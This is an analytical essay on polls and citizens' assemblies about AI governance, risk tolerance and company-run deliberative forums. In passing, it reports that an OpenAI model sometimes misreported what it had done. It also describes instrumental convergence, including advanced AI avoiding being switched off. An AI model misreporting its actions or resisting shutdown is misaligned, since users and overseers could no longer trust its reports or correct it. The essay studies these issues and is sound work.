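Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI. More than half of voters and more than half of researchers chose international treaties and organisations, including non-governmental ones. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose the companies that develop AI. The samples were small, so the difference between the groups is uncertain, but there is no sign that people who know the field better are more inclined to leave the job to industry.

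Newer results depend heavily on the options people were given. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, without offering an international body. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. In total, 61% chose some part of government, so industry led only because those voters were split over which part.

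When people rate each institution separately, they can distrust all of them. In Pew's 2026 study, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In YouGov's survey for Anthropic, however, companies ranked below government. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, a lower share than for government or international bodies and far below the 43% for independent experts. Both results can be right, because people may want the government to have the final say while doubting its competence. By September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

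Independent experts do best in these comparisons, but even they reach only 43%. An assembly's organisers therefore couldn't assume that members would believe a witness just because she had no ties to a developer. They would do better to let members ask her how she knows what she claims.

### How much risk people would accept

Pollsters more often ask about the pace of development than about an acceptable level of danger. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First asked respondents to choose between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose a pause, 31% chose carrying on and 22% didn't know. Many who chose a pause might have chosen a slowdown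 instead if Public First had offered one.

Most voters in the Fox News poll preferred caution even when the question mentioned a drawback. Eight in ten wanted careful development, and two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, reports that Americans want AI development to slow down and also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both might be possible if China slowed down too. Pollsters can record both answers without resolving the conflict, but members of an assembly would have to say what they want if China refuses.

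None of these questions measures risk tolerance, because the pace a respondent prefers depends both on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and on how much risk she would accept. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and would accept up to 10% in return for AI's benefits, while another puts it at 0.1% and would accept up to 0.01%. Both would tell a pollster to slow AI down, although the first would tolerate a thousand times as much risk as the second.

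The same problem affects comparisons with experts. In the 2023 survey, voters were more likely than researchers to want AI progress slowed or paused, and researchers were more likely to want it maintained or accelerated. Voters also thought the harms were more likely and worse, so the two groups could have the same tolerance for risk and still disagree about pace. Among Field's respondents, most of the AI safety researchers wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. This result also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from values and how much from estimates of the danger.

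### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

Field suspects that some experts are unworried about AI because they haven't encountered the arguments for worrying. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence. This is the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

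People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

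People may well worry about AI before they learn about its dangers, though, and that worry may lead them to read about the dangers and end up working on them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship that also funded the survey, so they were bound to know the vocabulary and likely to share the concern. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that alarm comes from ignorance of engineering, and that argument would be about as good as Field's.

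In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

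### What Anthropic's staff expect

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compares its employees' views with the public's. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The table also includes results from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and, for unemployment, from IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*.

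| | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Unemployment in 2030, according to most respondents | About 8% or less (workers) | Over 12% |

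The two groups agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast that will change. TecnoAndroid infers that privileged access to new models can't fully explain the disagreement, since it should also have affected judgments about current abilities. Occupation doesn't explain much either. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expect it to be able to do 40% of their work, which is only about a quarter of the way from 28% to 75%.

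Financial interest and self-selection may both make staff expect rapid progress. But financial interest doesn't easily explain why they would predict high unemployment, and they could be right, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery had reached 44% in a September survey of 7,613 adults, so the public may also be coming to expect faster progress. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which group judged the pace better.

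That still wouldn't settle who is right about the danger, because two engineers can both expect AI to win a Nobel Prize while one thinks it perfectly safe and the other is terrified. An assembly could reasonably give the views of Anthropic's staff more weight on what models will be able to do than on whether the company can control them.

### Is the public alarmed because it is uninformed?

Some evidence suggests that people with more experience of AI worry about it less. Machine learning researchers were less worried than voters in 2023, and people who use AI tend to like it more. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen other people use AI but had never used it themselves. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) describes the most frequent users as highly positive,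 though they were a fairly small group.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a substantial rise in chatbot use since 2024, but opinion has become more negative. If using AI made people calmer, concern should have fallen as use spread. Suppose 60% of non-users and 35% of users have a negative view, and the share of users rises from 40% to 60%. Negative views should then fall from 50% of the population to 45%. Because opinion became more negative instead, it must have worsened among users, non-users or both. Users may also be less negative than non-users partly because people who dislike AI avoid it.

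Chatbot use is a poor measure of knowledge, and people's own ratings of what they know don't fit the theory that ignorance causes alarm about AI much better. In trend data from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% said in April 2025 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 45% said so in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose. Because self-rated knowledge barely changed, ignorance can't easily explain the increase in alarm, although news about AI could have alarmed people without teaching them much.

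People can also be "informed" about AI in different ways, which seem to go with different levels of worry. A machine learning researcher knows how models work, a safety researcher knows the arguments about losing control of them, and a nurse or translator may know what AI is doing to her job. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and a sample of AI experts, found the experts far more enthusiastic about AI than the public. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough.

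Ignorance may explain some of the public's alarm about AI, but the surveys don't justify dismissing it as ignorant. They also can't show that people would still be alarmed after hearing a good argument against their view. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed in Quinnipiac's polls, from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, even though prominent warnings about AI came out in between. This is some evidence that opinion is stable, but most of those people had probably never had to defend their view to someone who knew the subject and disagreed.

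## Observation: citizens' panels on AI run by public bodies and universities

Several citizens' panels have given the public time to study and debate AI. A People's Panel ran beside Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024. Rose mentions American panels, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. University researchers organised three others, two in the United States and one in Switzerland. The panels' recommendations are easy to find, but evidence that deliberation improved their members' judgment is much harder to find.

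### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law had the strongest design, because its organisers also surveyed people who didn't deliberate. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in October 2025, and the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covered algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than chatbots. The topics were AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use these systems.

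Ordinary people are well placed to discuss much of this. Most have applied for a job or a home and can say whether they would want a human to reconsider a rejection, or whether an employer should be liable for a biased tool it bought. They would need experts to tell them how often the tools make mistakes and how much human review would cost.

The control groups matter because AI was constantly in the news, so opinions might have changed anyway. Suppose 60% of both national groups start out in favour of a right to human review, and support rises to 75% among participants and 64% in the control group. Only the 11-point difference between the groups might be due to deliberation. Sampling error could fairly easily produce a gap of about eight points between groups of this size, so an 11-point gap would be persuasive. For the much smaller Colorado groups, it could produce a gap of about 16 points,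 so 11 points would prove little. Tracking how each person's answers change makes both comparisons more sensitive, but the poll was still much better at measuring the effect on Americans in general than on Coloradans, who would live under the law.

Colorado legislators postponed enforcement of the state's AI law from February to the end of June 2026, Government Technology reports. In March a working group unanimously proposed a new version, which would apply when AI is used for "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. According to ArcaMax, it would exclude tools like spell-checkers and ChatGPT, and the governor, Jared Polis, backed it. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original law, said his priority was to give consumers access to the decision and "an opportunity to correct" (Birkeland 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*). By mid-June,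 according to Rose, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law.

The text that participants had discussed was out of date within eight months of the poll, which made their views on particular clauses much less useful. Their views on whether people should be able to challenge an algorithm's decision were still useful, because legislators were still arguing about that. On a subject that changes this quickly, answers to questions about principles will probably stay useful for longer than answers to questions about a bill.

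### Four days in Lausanne

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a slower and more open-ended process. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends at EPFL, a public technical university in Lausanne. EPFL and the University of Geneva organised the assembly, and Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran it. The members' task was to decide which issues mattered most and to write proposals for politicians and society; they had no bill to consider.

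The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend, about one for every 40 addresses. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and a little less right-wing. A weighted lottery corrected some of this imbalance. People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but only 37.5% of the final group.

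The lottery didn't balance members by their opinion of AI. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they didn't know enough, so the volunteers were probably more interested in AI than the general public.

On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they questioned Salathé and Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++, and identified eight groups of issues. They spent the third day reducing these to five and setting objectives. On the fourth day, they wrote, debated and approved their proposals, voting where they couldn't agree.

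Participants asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a task force on cybercrime. They also wanted a label certifying human work and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They proposed more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre to avoid what they called an "all-AI" world.

A poll would hardly have produced the last idea, and the proposals are generally more specific than the answers to the questionnaire, in which 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. But the proposals leave some of the hardest problems unsolved. To collect the levy, for example, officials would need a way to tell which job losses AI had caused and which provider was responsible. Members had one day to write proposals, so they would have found that difficult to work out. The OECD's assemblies met for far longer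 on average.

The 39 members who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start, and the change was statistically significant. Without a control group, it is hard to know why. The witnesses may have reassured them, or members may have arrived slightly in favour of AI and pushed each other further, as Sunstein would predict. Respondents to the original questionnaire were fairly evenly split, with 37% positive about AI's effect on society and 31% negative, but the volunteers may have been more positive. Members who had warmed to AI still wanted a good deal of new regulation.

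The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for academic and political discussion, and their report mentions no official commitment to respond. The lack of such a commitment is a common weakness of university-run panels, because no public authority has asked for their advice.

### When the convener benefits

EPFL's AI Center convened the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main witness, who was also one of the organisers. Members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research. Their examples of where the money might go included EPFL and Apertus, an open AI model that EPFL helped build. Salathé's introduction had covered open models and Swiss initiatives. A university can therefore be an expert with a stake, even if it sells nothing.

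The members may have reached this position without being steered. In the questionnaire, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so members may have arrived wanting a public alternative to American firms. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a high rating doesn't rule out influence, because people can't easily notice when an argument is missing, such as the case for spending the same money on hospitals.

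The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar case in Scotland, a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the public. The resulting report called for long-term funding to match the importance of the UK's national supercomputer, which the university hosts. It also called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, and the event's designer is a professor of democratic innovation. Both recommendations may be good, but the university and the designer have a stake in them. An organisation with no interest in research funding could check the results by putting the same questions to a new panel with different witnesses. This problem is more acute in forums that involve AI companies, such as the one on AI agents in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping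 AI*.

### Catastrophic risk

Neither the Colorado poll nor the Swiss assembly set out to judge how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or how much risk of one people should accept. Nor did an earlier American panel, the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which Zhang helped to run and describes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). Its "high-risk" systems used health records, images of faces, people's browsing and search histories, and administrative data. Such systems can do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false match by the police, but not on the scale that concerns people worried about extinction.

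In the Swiss case, members could choose their own agenda. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Members chose work as one of their five issues, but none of the five was about losing control of AI. The subject appears only in the preamble to their proposals, where they call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously and describe AI as a "good servant, bad master".

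There are several possible reasons. Members may have considered the danger and decided that other problems were more urgent, or thought that Switzerland could do little about models trained abroad but could retrain workers. The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and Swiss initiatives, while the politicians discussed digital sovereignty, regulation and data security. If no witness spends much time on loss of control, 40 people with four days are unlikely to develop a policy on it by themselves.

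Worry about uncontrollable AI therefore doesn't guarantee that an assembly will address it. A convener who wants citizens' judgment on catastrophic risk will have to ask for it explicitly and find witnesses who disagree about how large the risk is.

### What members learned

Zhang's assembly had more time and more witnesses than the Swiss one. Over eight days, 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states met by video and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. By the end, nearly all said they knew enough to explain to someone what AI is and does.

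That is encouraging, but members can feel informed without having learned much. EPFL's final report on the Swiss assembly describes members' satisfaction in detail but includes no test of what they had learned. A short test before and after the assembly, like the factual questions in the experiments on Oregon-style reviews, would have been better evidence, especially if a control group had also taken it.

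Some of the American assembly's conclusions were judgments about fairness and trust, which testing could not have confirmed or refuted. Members agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". They thought users who misuse a system bear some responsibility, but more members wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI accountable. Most also wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was to blame.

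Other questions will eventually have answers. In the Swiss questionnaire, about 34% of respondents thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their own job or field within five years, and 39% thought this unlikely. Only 14% thought AI would create more jobs in Switzerland than it eliminated. Organisers could, at very little cost, put questions like these to members and a control group before and after an assembly, and score the forecasts five years later.

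### Open consultations

Governments more often hold open consultations. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three of them in *Lost in Translation*. Australia asked about responsible AI, and Colombia asked about a plan for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. The United States asked about powerful models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for others to copy and modify. The American consultation came closest to addressing catastrophic risk, because it concerned "dual-use" models, which could also help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

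| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| From companies or the private sector | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| From universities, research bodies or think tanks | 15% | 58% | 8% |

The Australian percentages are shares of the published submissions. The Colombian ones aren't strictly comparable, because the government's form sorted people by where they worked, but almost 80% of those who replied claimed expertise in education, research or innovation. Most of the US comments came from individuals, but these were people who had noticed an official request about model weights and chosen to answer it. About a third stayed anonymous, and they strongly favoured open-source AI. Most Americans had probably never thought about it, so the comments don't show that the public favoured it too.

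EPFL's letter drew 734 replies from French-speaking Switzerland alone, more than any of these governments received from its whole country. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a questionnaire is much easier to complete than a policy submission. But the letter also went to people who would never have looked for a consultation, while Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had publicised its request widely. Australia did more than the others, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall that together drew about 550 participants, although it didn't publish their names.

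They also found little sign that officials had used the comments, and concluded that policymakers aren't really listening. That may be a little harsh, since an official can read a comment carefully and disagree with it. But unless officials explain why they disagree, outsiders can't tell whether they considered the comment.

Consultations do some things better than panels. A hospital or a software company can describe in detail how a rule would affect it, and a specialist can point out a flaw that no witness mentioned. Officials make a mistake when they count submissions as votes. They could instead give the most informative ones to a panel chosen by lottery, say who wrote them, and let members question the writers.

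### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Some campaigners want to give citizens' panels a place in international talks. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) reports that researchers and civil society groups launched a campaign for a "citizens' track" at a side event on the second day.

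Preparations had begun in March, when more than 50 people joined a first meeting, described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). In its white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks those who lead international AI talks to create "docking points", places in the official process where they would consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and deliberation across borders, and practitioners to share good briefing materials. Landemore and Tang's proposed global assembly could fit into this plan, but the campaign relies more on many smaller events.

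Davies writes that the evidence clearly shows participation can bring people into highly technical global discussions, and that it makes decisions more legitimate and harder for powerful interests to capture. The American and Swiss members evidently coped with the subject, which supports the first claim but doesn't show that they judged it accurately. Resistance to capture depends on who pays and who picks the witnesses. Some of the campaign's supporters also organise deliberations, so they would gain if the UN commissioned more.

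The quality of the findings that reach the UN will depend on how local organisers recruit. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which also differ in recruitment and preparation. If a community centre invites whoever is interested, the result resembles an open consultation more than a panel chosen by lottery. It might still reveal a problem that delegates had overlooked, such as a translation tool that fails in a local language, but it would be poor evidence of how much risk the world's population is willing to accept. Delegates would therefore need to know how each group chose its members before combining the results.

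By September 2026, the campaign had about 30 supporting organisations and a temporary secretariat. The Citizens' Track on AI website announced workshops that month in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign had also sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, which the United Nations has scheduled for New York in May 2027. It hopes to influence an AI summit in Geneva the same year.

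It is still a campaign, not an official part of the UN. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes in the official summary of the July meeting, but the term usually refers to companies, researchers and organised groups, and CADE doesn't mention citizens' assemblies. The UN has an international scientific panel on AI but no equivalent body for citizens to advise delegates on how much risk to accept. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the Dialogue's new co-chairs to use the scientific panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when planning the next meeting.

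## Observation: public deliberation run or paid for by AI companies

AI companies also convene citizens. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines deliberative democracy projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company can put a recommendation straight into its product, which a university can't do. But the company also picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers, and it has money at stake in both.

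### The Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Some of these companies build AI models, and PayPal and DoorDash could make money from agents that shop for people. A PayPal executive hoped the forum would help shape "the future of agentic commerce".

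Participants received a briefing, talked in small groups online and questioned experts in live sessions. Academics, civil society groups and non-profits vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also sat on the expert panels. They included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and academics from two Indian institutions.

This vetting is a safeguard against a one-sided briefing, but not all the vetters were outsiders. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, also advised the companies. CIP announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined Stanford and the companies in convening the event. An organisation that helps plan an event may find it harder to notice what the agenda leaves out.

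Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for high-stakes medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if users had privacy protections and control, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture, but by asking users about their norms instead of guessing from their location or language. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

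These are sensible preferences, but participants couldn't check whether agents describe their actions accurately, and user approval depends on that. If an agent tells its user that it is about to pay a $200 bill and she approves, her approval protects her only if the agent has described the payment correctly. OpenAI's Astra model sometimes misreported what it had done. The forum can show that people would accept riskier agents if a safeguard worked, but the company still has to show that it does.

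Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 edition with more companies and a wider range of topics.

### Questions the companies didn't ask

Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both start from the premise that companies will build agents. Neither covers whether they should, how quickly, or how great a risk of serious accidents is acceptable. A participant who thought nobody should yet sell agents that can move money could argue for strict approval rules, but she had no obvious place under these questions to argue for waiting.

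Deliberative polls can cover broader questions. The same Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had held its poll on Colorado's AI law a month earlier, using much the same method but a very different agenda.

This could have happened without the companies vetoing anything. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the forum would improve "product market fit", build trust with users and help companies develop common standards. A company with those aims will naturally ask how people want to use its product, but it has little reason to ask whether the product should exist.

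*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) presents the Stanford forums as part of a wider programme and expresses the hope that they will help society move towards "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear". A neutral convener would want to find out whether the resistance was justified.

So far, citizens have had more say in whether an agent should ask about its user's customs than in how fast companies build more powerful agents. Companies and governments are settling the larger questions elsewhere. Austin describes a White House meeting in late September 2026 where the leaders of the top AI companies signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which took part in the 2025 forum, are also setting up a body to coordinate safety testing before release. Austin objects that such decisions are made in private meetings.

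### Earlier projects by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Meta has run the largest of these events. In 2022 it consulted more than 6,300 people in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, which involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed ten questions, including whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

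Participants' views of AI became more positive, especially among those who had known little about it before. Siu sees this as a sign of the value of informed discussion. Stanford used a control group in each country, so the forum itself probably caused the change. But if the briefing kept to those ten questions, participants might have learned a lot about chatbots without hearing the strongest reasons to worry about AI. Their views would then be better informed on the topics discussed but perhaps too favourable overall.

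To Meta's credit, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) published the findings through Stanford in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, which makes it harder for Meta to hide unwelcome results. It is less clear what Meta changed as a result. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, says that the forums' feedback "helps inform how we innovate", which does not commit the company to anything. After Meta's earlier assemblies on social media, the Behavioural Insights Team likewise said that Meta could refine and test the shortlisted options.

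Anthropic worked with CIP in 2023 to write a public constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers then made several choices that affected the result:

- They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read about it, because participants in a pilot had been confused. The sample therefore left out people who had paid AI no attention.
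- CIP removed statements that it considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible, among other reasons, which left 275. One of the rejected statements would have kept AI from people with criminal records.
- Anthropic kept only the statements that won agreement in both of the opinion groups that the software had identified. This excluded a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and also its near opposite.

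Looking for agreement is a reasonable way to find shared rules, but it leaves out the conflicts over values. The company then has to settle those conflicts itself, although they are where it most needs outside judgement.

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. People found them equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, a difference Anthropic calls clear but small. This is one of the few measured improvements from public input, although avoiding stereotypes is a very different task from judging the chance of a catastrophe.

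Anthropic later used one clause from the public's version for a model it released. But according to Landemore, a small internal team, helped by the model itself and a few outside experts but not by the public, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

OpenAI began by giving $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say* lists as one lesson that results often leaned towards people already optimistic about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

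For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen. To compare their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This supports the Spec less than it seems to because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

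Where people disagreed with the model, OpenAI's researchers and other AI systems drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI admits that participants judged each example without weighing the trade-offs between principles, and that it never asked them whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

Neither this exercise nor Anthropic's gave participants much chance to reconsider their views, so both were closer to elaborate opinion polls than to mini-publics. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that most AI-based tools for democracy infer people's preferences and are not meant to transform them.

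### How much power the companies gave up

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to the public. A table in the paper applies the scale to a company that must decide how much deception to tolerate in a model before releasing it.

| Level | Who sets the limit on deception |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
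| 1 | A citizens' panel gives advice, and the company interprets it as it likes. |
| 2 | The panel writes a limit, which applies unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | The panel's limit is binding if it is feasible. |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically under set conditions, for example whenever a model passes a certain level of ability. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet. |

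Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's public constitution arguably reached it too. By the same definitions, the Industry-Wide Forum and OpenAI's 2025 exercise belong at level 1, because the companies could do what they liked with the results. OpenAI's grants paid for prototypes and gave nobody a say in a particular decision, so they were at level 0. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing in advance how it would merge, reword and reject the public's statements.

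A company can give up more control than this. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of specialists, makes binding rulings on individual social media posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4. But the board's broader policy advice isn't binding, and Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Meta's AI forums do use representative samples, but these can only advise the company.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly made decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. They therefore assess the quality of the process separately. Two of the co-authors worked for Meta and another for Remesh, a platform that hosts public consultations. Although the paper doesn't flatter Meta, they may have an interest in companies consulting the public more.

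### How a convener can steer a fair discussion

A company can influence the outcome even if the briefing is accurate and the moderators are neutral. The easiest way is probably through the list of options.

Suppose 100 people discuss AI agents that manage savings. After hearing the evidence, 45 think that nobody should sell these agents yet, 35 would allow them if users approve every payment, and 20 would let them act without approval. If the final questionnaire offers only the last two options, the 45 opponents will probably choose user approval because they object to it less. The company can then use honest answers to report that 80% support agents with user approval, even though the largest group thought that nobody should sell them yet.

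A panel can also have more influence if it meets early. It might persuade a company that hasn't started work on an agent to build something else. By a month before launch, the company has already spent the money and is unlikely to cancel, though the panel might still get a clearer warning added.

The company also decides which results to use. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes that would sit higher in the Spec's hierarchy of rules, so public input has the least effect on the most fundamental rules. A high adoption rate can overstate the public's influence. If participants ask for 20 changes and the company makes the 12 it was already planning, it can truthfully say it accepted most of them, although the panel changed nothing. Outsiders could detect this if the company published its plans before the panel met.

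Some people inside the industry recognise these problems. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of them from AI companies, about involving the public. One, from a large company, recalled a project team being told to "go back and get a different answer". Several thought consulting people was the right thing to do, but others saw it mainly as a way to build products that sell. Groves and colleagues conclude that these efforts gave participants no power to decide anything and had little lasting effect on the companies.

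The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before most of the projects described here, and one person's memory is not enough to establish how often companies ask for a different answer. The interviews also suggest a more innocent reason for narrow agendas. Staff found that people gave clearer feedback about a specific product. When one team asked the public about the benefits and harms of AI in general, the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no use in it. After an experience like this, an organiser could decide to ask only about product features without meaning to avoid the bigger questions, but those questions would still go unanswered.

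### Chatbots as facilitators and sources of information

AI companies can also supply the tools for deliberation. Software on Stanford's platform already moderates video discussions in groups of about ten. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that the technology exists to extend deliberation to far more people, but calls for research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

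Landemore's August 2026 plan for a worldwide consultation gives chatbots a much larger role. OpenAI, Google and Meta each have roughly a billion monthly users, so their chatbots could question a large part of humanity and produce a draft statement within months. People would then test the draft in live online discussions with AI facilitators, and finally in local and national assemblies leading to a global one. No court could enforce the result, but she hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

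The questions are far broader than those in the companies' own forums and include who should govern AI. The speed is plausible, since in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude, in 159 countries, within a week. But a consultation through chatbots mostly reaches people who use them. In the YouGov poll from March 2026, Americans who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves were considerably more negative about it than Americans in general. The draft would therefore probably make humanity look keener on AI than it is.

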